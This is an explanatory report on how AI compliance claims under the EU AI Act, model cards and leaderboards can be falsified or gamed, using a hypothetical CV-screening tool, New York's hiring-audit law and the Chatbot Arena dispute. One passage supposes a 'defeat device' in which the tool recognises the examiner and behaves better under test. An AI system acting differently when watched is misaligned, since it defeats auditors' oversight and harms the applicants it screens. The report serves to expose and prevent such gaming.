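# Fraud and gaming in AI conformity assessments and model documentation

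## What is an AI compliance claim, and what counts as faking or gaming one?

An AI compliance claim is a statement that an AI system, or the company that makes it, meets a law, a standard or the company's own published policy. Companies make these claims in public documents about their models, in files that regulators can demand, and through outside examiners whom they usually pay. Buyers and regulators rely on these claims because few of them can test the system themselves. Some claims rest on fabricated evidence, while others mislead readers using only true statements.

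Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads CVs and picks out the applicants worth interviewing. The company is the provider, which in EU law means whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. In its published policy, the company promises that the tool will shortlist women at no less than 95% of the rate for men, so if 30% of men are shortlisted, at least 28.5% of women should be too. The provider makes a compliance claim when it announces that the tool meets this policy and complies with EU law.

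The evidence for the claim is a test in which the provider's engineers ran the tool on 1,000 old CVs, half from men and half from women, counted who got through, and arrived at 97%. An outside examiner looks over some of their records and signs a letter. An employer reads the claim and the letter and buys the tool, and a regulator may one day ask for the full file. The engineers saw every test they ran, but the examiner sees only what the provider hands over, the employer sees only a percentage and a signature, and an applicant the tool turns down will probably see nothing.

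### The three documents

A model card is a document in which a provider describes a model's uses, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Before that, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers compared models mainly by their performance on a whole test set. An overall score can hide poor performance for a particular group of people, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them. They included sample cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original format's nine headings, including the model's basic details, its intended use, the data and measures behind its test results,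 ethical questions, and known caveats and advice for users. It also reports a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

A system card does the same job for the model together with its surrounding safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) name OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that publish system cards, and note that the industry has no standard structure for them, so providers have wide freedom over what to include. In California, the makers of the largest models have slightly less freedom. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires "frontier developers" to publish a transparency report with each new model, and allows a model card or system card to serve as that report. According to the National Law Review, the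 term covers those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The maker of a CV tool would normally be far below that threshold.

A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires one for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists the areas the assessment must cover: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

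A conformity assessment is a procedure that produces documents. The Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation and show it to authorities on request, but most of it is not public. It must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, according to the amended statute in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. The provider also signs a declaration of conformity, a short statement that the system complies, for which the provider alone is responsible. For a CV tool, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. Certain other systems require the involvement of a notified body, a third-party organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products.

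An audit attestation is a signed statement by an outside examiner who has checked a claim and found it true. (Hardware attestation, an unrelated term, means a chip's signed message about which software ran on it.) A provider's own account of outside testing is not an audit attestation. For example, Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that OpenAI's system cards describe evaluations by METR and Apollo, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI publishes those cards, and the testers' own reports may be different and longer.

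| | Model card | Conformity assessment | Audit attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The provider | The provider, for a CV tool | The outside examiner |
| Who checks it? | No one, unless the provider invites someone | The provider itself; authorities can ask for the file later | No one by default; notified bodies answer to a national authority |
| Who may read it? | Anyone, once the provider publishes it | Anyone can read the declaration and the instructions for use, for most systems; only authorities and assessors see the full file | Whoever the provider and examiner agree to show |
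| Does law require it? | Not for a CV tool; in California it can meet a frontier developer's reporting duty | Yes in the EU, but not until December 2027 for a CV tool | Not for a CV tool under EU law |

Some local rules go further on the last point. New York City, for instance, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit. A committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) describes a draft that would have required large developers to have yearly third-party audits from 2030. The section as enacted dropped this duty, and large developers must only summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

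The provider of the CV tool writes the model card and conducts the conformity assessment. EU law doesn't require an outside check before the sale, so an employer who wants an independent review has to ask for one.

### Five ways a claim goes wrong

Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women. The true ratio is 83%, well short of the promised 95%, so the provider's claim is false or at best hollow. The published 97% could have come about in any of these ways.

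1. Invented evidence. The engineers never ran the test, and a manager typed "97%" into the model card. This is falsification, which means making or using evidence known to be untrue.

2. Selective reporting, which means running many tests or variants and publishing only the favourable ones. The engineers ran the test on ten different batches of CVs, and the card contains the one batch that came out well. Luck does a surprising amount of the work here. With 500 men and 500 women in a batch, a tool whose true ratio is 83% will still score 95% or better about one time in ten. Over ten separate batches, the chance of at least one such score is about two in three.

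3. A system that behaves differently under test. The tool recognises the examiner's account and applies a correction in favour of women that no paying employer ever gets. Engineers call such a mechanism a defeat device: it makes a product perform better under official test than in ordinary use. An examiner with only black-box access, meaning permission to send inputs and see outputs without sight of the model's internals, data or code, has little chance of noticing the switch.

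4. A scope drawn to avoid the hard question. The provider tests the tool on graduate applicants for office jobs, where men and women fare alike, and sells it to warehouses and hospitals.

5. An examiner who does not examine. The auditor copies the 97% from the provider's summary into a letter, signs it and sends an invoice.

The fourth is easy to underrate because drawing a boundary is a normal and necessary part of testing. The AI Act lets the provider set the initial boundary by defining a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act also requires accuracy figures for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so a narrower stated purpose means fewer groups to report on. But because sales material counts, a provider that advertises to hospitals will struggle to claim that the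 system was not intended for use there.

These faults also combine. A defeat device is much safer for the provider if the examiner does not look closely, and a narrow scope gives the provider a respectable-sounding excuse for selective reporting.

### Fraud, gaming and honest error

A wrong number can be an honest mistake. For example, a script might scramble the sex labels in the test file. This mixes men and women in both groups, which pulls the two measured rates towards each other and can turn 83% into 97% without anyone knowing. Auditors of company accounts have long dealt with this problem. The auditing standard of the FRC, the UK regulator of auditors, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind the misstatement was intentional. Audit New Zealand's *Fraud*, a guide from the public-sector auditor, describes error as a mistake, an oversight or a misreading of the facts.

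Documentation can also go out of date. The 97% may have been right in March, but in June the provider retrained the tool on newer CVs, the ratio fell, and nobody updated the card. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to keep the declaration of conformity up to date and to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies. An outdated card is neither fraud nor gaming as long as nobody at the provider realises it is no longer true. If the sales team keeps quoting 97% after the engineers have told them about the drop, the provider is using evidence it knows to be untrue, which is falsification. This is hard to establish in large companies, where the people who know about the drop may never speak to the people who write the brochure.

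The invented, mistaken and outdated 97% figures look identical to a buyer. They differ in who knew what, and when, but the evidence is in test logs, messages and dated reports that the buyer never sees. Fraud is also harder to find than error because the people responsible are trying to hide it. Willoughby's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* mentions forgery and deliberate failure to record transactions, and adds that collusion makes concealment even harder to detect. In the CV case, collusion would mean an examiner who takes part in the deception.

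Gaming means meeting the letter of a test or rule while defeating its purpose, without necessarily stating anything false. Selective reporting shows the difference from fraud most clearly. "In a test on 1,000 CVs, women reached the shortlist at 97% of the rate for men" is true of the one good batch. It becomes a lie only if the provider adds that it ran no other tests, or that the result is typical. Likewise, every figure about graduate applicants in the warehouse example is correct. With a defeat device, the score is real, but the provider makes a false statement when it says, or signs a form saying, that the examiner tested the same product that customers receive. Whether the idle examiner's letter is false depends on its wording. "We tested the tool" is false, while "we reviewed the information supplied to us" may be accurate but worth very little as evidence.

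This distinction matters first for detection. A reviewer who checks each sentence of the model card against the records should find the invented result, because there is no test behind it, but could check a gamed card just as carefully and pass it. Stopping falsification takes better proof that results are genuine, while stopping gaming takes rules about which tests a provider must run, on whom, and which results it must publish, so that the missing nine batches are themselves a breach.

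The distinction also matters for liability, because fraud in the plain sense requires a knowing falsehood and a gamed claim may contain none. The two can still overlap, since the auditors' definition of fraud, which Willoughby quotes, is based on "the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage", and a person can deceive with true sentences. California bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so literal truth is not a complete defence there. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, an exemption that a California Assembly analysis lists among the amendments narrowing the bill. A company accused of selective reporting under a rule like that would presumably answer that its experts judged the published test to be the most representative. That answer would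 be difficult to disprove without a record of the other tests and of when the experts formed that view.

None of this has yet come up in an EU high-risk assessment, because those assessments are not yet mandatory. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law, postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as CV tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. There is therefore no record of fraud or honesty in these assessments to study. The evidence on how such claims fail comes from documents that AI companies publish voluntarily or under newer laws such as California's, from experiments on audits, and from industries such as car-making, where official tests have been compulsory for decades.

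## Where is an EU conformity assessment open to abuse?

In an EU conformity assessment, the provider makes most of the decisions about its own system, and outside assessors take part for only a few kinds of system. The provider decides whether the rules for high-risk AI apply, what the system is for, which tests to include in the technical documentation, whether that documentation is good enough, and whether an update calls for a new assessment. It can get any of these decisions wrong by mistake, or deliberately in order to cheat.

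The AI Act of 2024 sets out the procedure, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of it in July 2026. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the weak points can be identified from the legal text but not yet from how anyone has behaved. A New York City hiring law offers the closest evidence of what companies do when they judge whether a rule covers them.

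### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

Article 6 of the Act classifies a system as high-risk based on either the product it belongs to or what people use it for.

The product rule covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under one of the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those for toys, lifts and medical devices. It applies only where the safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, found that if the safety law requires no outside assessment, the AI in the product does not count as high-risk, so the provider escapes the Act's requirements on data, testing and human oversight as well as the outside check. Their example is custom-made medical devices. EU device law exempts nearly all of these from outside assessment, even in its highest risk class, with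 an exception for implants. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, which gives a manufacturer a reason to call its product custom-made.

A provider might also argue that its AI is not a safety component. The 2026 amendments make this somewhat easier by excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. But under the same amendments, a component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a lift manufacturer can't avoid the rules by describing its door sensor as a comfort feature.

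The rule about uses depends on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, among them biometrics, education, employment and border control. Article 6(3), however, lets the provider of a listed system exempt itself if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
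- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence the human judgement without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling roughly means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. Scoring job applicants is profiling, so a CV tool that does this doesn't qualify. A dishonest provider could describe the tool as software that extracts qualifications from CVs and presents them to a recruiter, which sounds preparatory, and leave out that it also sorts the applicants by predicted fit. A recruiter with 400 names will start at the top of the list and may never reach the bottom. Whether the tool influences decisions depends on habits like this, and the provider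 has little reason to look into them.

The provider must write down its reasons before the sale, register the system in an EU database and give the reasons to a national authority on request. The original Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the reasons and a list of the countries where the system was on sale, but the European Union deleted both items in 2026. The entry still gives the provider, the system, its intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on. The legislators argued that lighter paperwork is proportionate for systems that pose little risk, and that authorities can still obtain the full reasoning. This is fair for a system that qualifies, but the summary would have helped outsiders judge whether it does. A rival or a journalist will now see that a provider calls its CV tool "preparatory", but not why.

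A provider that decides its system falls outside Annex III altogether leaves even less of a record. It needs no exemption, so it doesn't have to register the system in the database or write down its reasons. Outsiders can't tell a company that has honestly concluded that the rules don't apply from one that is evading them.

### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has this problem because each employer judges in the first instance whether the law covers its own hiring tool. The law covers only automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers who use one must obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary online and notify applicants. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023.

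Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. The researchers could not tell whether the others had broken the law, used no tool that it covered, or decided that their tool was not covered, a situation they called "null compliance". The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many employers broke the law, but they show that the public could not find out which ones had.

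The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law and published the results in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Nobody had ruled on the 17 cases, and 32 companies is a small group. Still, the two reviews produced very different counts, so a low number of recorded violations is weak evidence of compliance unless the enforcer investigates thoroughly.

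The EU's rules are better than New York's in one respect. Annex III names hiring tools, and a provider that exempts itself under Article 6(3) has to register, whereas a New York employer that decides it is out of scope files nothing. The New York evidence applies most closely to EU providers that decide their systems fall outside Annex III, since they file nothing either.

### Writing the purpose and compiling the file

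Once a provider accepts that its system is high-risk, it must define the intended purpose, which determines whom the tests have to cover. The Act also requires testing against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but the provider chooses the thresholds. No article sets a minimum ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates, so the provider of the CV tool could promise 95%, 80% or no specific figure, if it can defend the choice as appropriate. The main restraint on defining the purpose narrowly is the duty to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the stated purpose that people are likely to try.

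A disclaimer can relieve a developer of even more responsibility than a narrowly stated purpose can. Suppose a developer sells a general text-analysis tool, and a customer turns it into a hiring tool. Under Article 25, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the conformity assessment. The developer must normally help by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that no one may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the customer to assess a system whose inner workings it has never seen. Developers have good reasons to include such a sentence, since they can't test for every use a customer might invent. It would look much more suspicious if the developer's sales staff were pitching the tool to recruiters, and an authority could use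 the pitch as evidence.

The provider then compiles the technical documentation. Annex IV lists the contents, including:

- the design choices and the reasons for them;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned them;
- the testing methods, the measures of accuracy and an explanation of why those measures are appropriate;
- the test logs and "all test reports";
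- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the product after sale.

The word "all" applies to selective reporting, so if the provider of the CV tool ran ten tests and filed one, the file breaks Annex IV even if every number in it is true. The advance thresholds should also help, because a provider that has to name its pass mark before testing can't pick whichever mark it happened to reach. But no outsider holds a record of what happened, which weakens both rules. The provider keeps the logs, and it can delete nine of them, or call nine of the tests "exploratory" and never write reports on them. It can also write the "advance" threshold after seeing the results, because it does not have to lodge a copy with anyone before testing. An authority that opens the file three years later will see only one test and a threshold with a plausible earlier date.

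Small companies, and some slightly larger ones, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. The Commission still has to design the form, and its design will affect how much evidence companies can leave out. If the form required only "test results" and not the number of test runs, companies could more easily report their best runs without revealing the others.

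### Choosing who checks

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV tools and other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities |
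| AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since the 2026 changes, machinery | Sector laws that have yet to take in the Act's requirements |

Biometric systems here include those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions.

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to check that the AI system complies, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. None of these steps requires the provider to rerun tests or show the file to anyone, so a provider that invents a test result is the only one who checks it before sale. Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control is a one-time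 exercise, with no equivalent of the regular audits that a notified body carries out.

A notified body has much stronger powers under Annex VII. It reviews the quality management system and the documentation, can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Where necessary, it can get full access to the training and test data. It can also enter the premises where the developers work, and it carries out periodic audits. These powers would expose many invented results, because an assessor who asks for the data behind a test will notice if there are none.

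A notified body can access the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and submitted a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, but if the system contains a defeat device, the provider's documents will look sound and the system will pass its tests. The notified body may therefore never have grounds for the request that would expose the device.

The provider of a biometric system can normally choose its notified body, so it can start with the one reputed to be the most lenient. It can't quietly apply to one after another until one approves the system, because it must declare that it has not applied to another body at the same time, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals.

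The 2026 amendments give the Commission a role in a few cases. Its AI Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale, which in practice mainly applies to biometric systems. The Commission must pass the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and which it can dismiss for poor work. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

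Jacobs and colleagues had warned that, for AI in regulated products, the original Act allowed some assessments to examine the AI system but not the organisation that maintains it, and that the Commission's draft amendment would have allowed the reverse. The law as adopted closed both gaps by requiring an assessment of the quality management system, with follow-up audits, as well as the technical checks from Annex VII.

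### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's *Official Journal* has published a reference to it, a system that conforms to the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. An authority that thinks such a system breaks the law then has the burden of proof, rather than the provider. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which have the same effect.

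Standards are useful to honest providers because the Act is vague. For example, it requires data that are "sufficiently representative", and a standard could explain how to measure that. But a standard can also turn a broad duty into a checklist. If it required providers to document a bias test but set no pass mark, a provider could document a terrible result and still conform.

Standards also affect who assesses a biometric system. A provider that has applied them in full may use internal control, which means assessing itself, but one that has applied only part of them needs a notified body. The provider is the first to judge whether it has applied them in full, so a provider that falsely claims to have done so also avoids the assessor most likely to notice.

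The standards for high-risk AI systems are late. The European Union gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and told the Commission to have them ready in good time for the new dates. If they are not ready, every biometric system will need outside assessment, because Article 43 requires it where neither standards nor common specifications exist. A product manufacturer whose safety law allows self-assessment on the basis of standards will also lose that option. But most Annex III systems, including CV-screening tools, will stay under internal control. Their providers will describe their own solutions in the technical documentation, with no common standard to measure them against and no outside check.

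### Finding enough notified bodies

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems as a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. It must be independent of the providers it assesses, must not sell them consultancy, and must have permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to its designation if it is accredited, and two months if it is not.

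One week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming the national authorities that make these designations, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries had not appointed anyone to designate assessors for medical AI. The 2026 law cites the slow creation of national assessment frameworks as another reason for delay.

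As a stopgap, the law allows notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in those products too. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, but it is unclear whether they can keep assessing AI after that date while they wait for a decision. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. The operative article sets only the deadline for applying. If the recital is right, the arrangement will lapse about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, and a body still waiting for its designation would have to stop assessing AI just as demand arrives.

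The stopgap also requires that the body's existing approval covered its independence and competence, including its knowledge of AI. An authority that approved a body years ago to assess heart valves probably didn't ask about machine learning. Authorities that apply the condition strictly would therefore have to turn away many experienced bodies, while lenient ones would let people who don't understand AI certify it.

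### The case for self-assessment

Internal control was a deliberate choice, not a favour to industry. EU product law has long offered a choice of standard assessment procedures, some of which involve no outside body. Under the Commission's guide to product rules, which Jacobs and colleagues quote, legislators should choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards. Toy makers, for example, can assess certain toys themselves if they apply harmonised standards. A recital to the original AI Act applied similar reasoning to Annex III. Professional certifiers had worked mostly in product safety, and hiring or credit systems posed different kinds of risk, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

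Outside assessment also costs money, which hurts a small company more than a large one. It takes time repeatedly, because a provider under Annex VII has to submit any change that could affect compliance to the notified body for a decision. That is tolerable for a lift but might be unworkable for software that changes every fortnight. And if every hiring, education and credit system needed a certificate by December 2027, the few qualified assessors would either cause delays or start approving files they had barely read. A careful internal review by engineers who know the system could well be better than a rushed outside one.

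Failures in AI systems can be harder to notice than failures in toys and other products. A family can see that a toy has broken and complain, but a rejected job applicant can't tell whether a CV tool was unfair without knowing how it treated thousands of other people. Self-assessment before sale is easier to defend where failures become apparent afterwards, and many failures in Annex III systems won't do so on their own. Finding them depends largely on whether authorities ask for files and test products already on the market.

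Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission require outside assessment for other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. But internal control produces almost no public evidence of how well it works. Authorities would give the Commission some evidence if they drew a random sample of files each year and repeated some of the tests. Opening files only after complaints would mostly reveal failures that someone had already noticed.

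### Signing, marking and registering

After the assessment, the provider signs the declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the signatory's name and function, but does not require any particular seniority or a statement that the signatory has read the file. A sales director could sign in good faith without knowing that an engineer had made up a test result. The declaration contains no test results, but the provider must keep it for ten years, so a later investigator will at least have a date, a claim and a named person to start with.

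The provider then affixes the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms with EU law. Software carries a digital version. Whether a notified body spent months on the system or the provider checked its own file in an afternoon, the mark looks the same, except that a notified body's identification number follows it if one took part. Few buyers will know to look for the number, and a provider can truthfully advertise its CV tool as "CE marked" either way. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a completed assessment often does not justify concluding that a system meets every safety requirement.

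Before the sale, the provider also registers most Annex III systems in the EU database. The entry includes the intended purpose, a brief description of the system's data and logic, the declaration and, usually, the instructions for use. It does not include the test reports, and Article 49 does not require anyone to approve it. The database can preserve the wording of a provider's claims, so that people can compare them with the sales brochure. It will be less useful for tracing a system's effects, because private employers, unlike public bodies, do not have to register their use of high-risk systems. A job applicant, for example, won't be able to look up which companies used the CV tool. Providers register systems for policing, migration and border control in a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems in national registers.

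### Deciding whether an update needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which also includes unplanned changes to the system's intended purpose. Under Annex VII the provider must report relevant changes to the notified body, which decides whether they need a new assessment, but under internal control the provider makes that decision alone.

The June retraining lowered women's shortlisting rate in the CV tool, which affects compliance if the provider committed to 95% in the file. But the provider learns of the fall only if it repeats the test. Until then, it can honestly say that it knows of no change that affects compliance, so a provider that wants to avoid paying for a second assessment has a reason not to repeat the test. The duty to monitor the system after sale should prevent this, but the provider also writes the monitoring plan.

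The provider can also avoid a new assessment by describing changes in advance. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes described in the original file do not count as substantial modifications. This sensibly avoids a new assessment every time a system learns from new data, but it also gives providers a reason to describe their plans vaguely. A statement such as "We will periodically update the model to improve its performance" could cover almost any change. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Under internal control, however, only the provider judges before sale whether the description is detailed enough.

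The widest loophole is for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union's 2026 law clarifies that one lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of the same model. A company could launch its CV tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without any conformity assessment. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by August 2030. The design condition is a real constraint for software, because a provider that updates its product every few weeks can keep the exemption only by claiming that none of the changes was significant.

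## How can a model card mislead its readers?

Providers have published model cards for years, mostly by choice, so there is a public record of model card failures, while there is none for EU conformity assessments. A provider can mislead readers by what it leaves out, which model it tests, how it runs the tests and what it concludes from them. In the best-documented case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rating that drew criticism came from a real test.

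### What the cards leave out

Providers have been much better at describing a model's performance than at filling in the other parts of Mitchell and colleagues' original format. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled 43 ethical requirements, mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation formats, and looked for each one in ten real cards. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

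All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training process or the test results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time or protect it from attack. The original format has a section for the factors that affect accuracy, but the researchers found very little about them in the cards. They suspect the gaps are partly due to the format, which left "ethical considerations" vague and put them at the end. Ten is a small sample, and since half of the cards had been praised, the average card is probably worse.

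*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety testing and about 60% mentioned bias, often in a sentence or two. The cards used 947 section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so even a diligent buyer would struggle to compare two cards.

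The most detailed evidence on the big companies comes from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. The researchers had replaced 55 of the questions and made others stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Companies that submit reports tend to score higher. The results on testing are more useful here than the average:

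| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |
| Results, at release, of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| A risk test that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| Tests of whether the safeguards work | 3 |

Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the difference between the first and fourth rows. Good ability scores help sell a model, while published risks may help someone sue.

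Readers should treat an overall transparency score with caution, because it depends heavily on the checklist. xAI, the maker of Grok, came joint last in the index with 14 out of 100, yet Mamirov and colleagues placed it among the best providers, at about 80%. They gave nearly half of their marks for covering safety topics, used three language models to do the marking, and included models outside the index. Their method measures how fully a provider has written about a subject, so a provider can score well with documentation that still misleads.

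Longer documents don't solve this problem. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 recent cards, lists the September 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Few buyers will read all of it, and even fewer will notice that a test is missing.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

The provider of the CV tool could reach 97% by testing one tool on ten batches of CVs. A provider can also test many versions of a model and publish the best version's score.

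Suppose a company trains 27 variants of a model, each of which would get 60% of questions right in the long run. It tests each variant on a fresh set of 500 questions. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance shifts a score, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so the company can expect its best variant to score about 64.4%. If it publishes that score, it reports a real test result, but one that overstates the accuracy its customers will get by about 4.4 points.

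The effect would be smaller if all 27 variants answered the same 500 questions. Some of the luck in a test comes from the questions, and an easy set raises every variant's score. Picking the highest scorer benefits only from differences between variants, and similar variants tend to get the same questions right. If the luck in any two scores had a correlation of 0.8, the expected gain would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), falling from 4.4 points to about 2. If every variant gave identical answers, choosing among them would gain nothing. The shared questions might still be too easy overall, but testing more variants wouldn't increase that error.

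An honest company can easily remove this bias by testing the winner again on 500 new questions and publishing only the second result, which will average 60%. The same arithmetic applies when a provider searches among models for one that passes a fairness test.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, adjusting for the strength of the models it was compared with. Its ranking became the best known for chatbots, and companies quote their ratings when they launch a model.

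*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some providers had entered several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, seen the ratings in private and made public only the variant they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main site before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and another 16 on the site's ranking for image tasks. Google had 10. The researchers saw no private variants from university labs.

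The researchers couldn't see the ratings that Meta received in private, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. In the simulation, a provider's best rating rose with the number of variants it tried, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that entered only once. The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the result depended on how widely the simulated variants differed, which it said the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. If Arena is right, picking the luckiest variant mainly affects the order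 of closely matched models.

The researchers also ran a test on the site itself, entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. Arena is right about the noise, but a provider that can choose the higher of two noisy ratings still moves up the table without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and Arena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best version.

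The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was fair. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every provider could use it. By its count, it had helped Cohere, where most of the paper's authors worked, test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. But it also promised to state explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy wasn't clear. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because Cohere's models compete on the site, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, and Arena was defending its own product.

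### Testing one version and releasing another

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch post, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different model to the public, and users soon noticed that it didn't produce the long, lively, emoji-filled answers that had won over voters.

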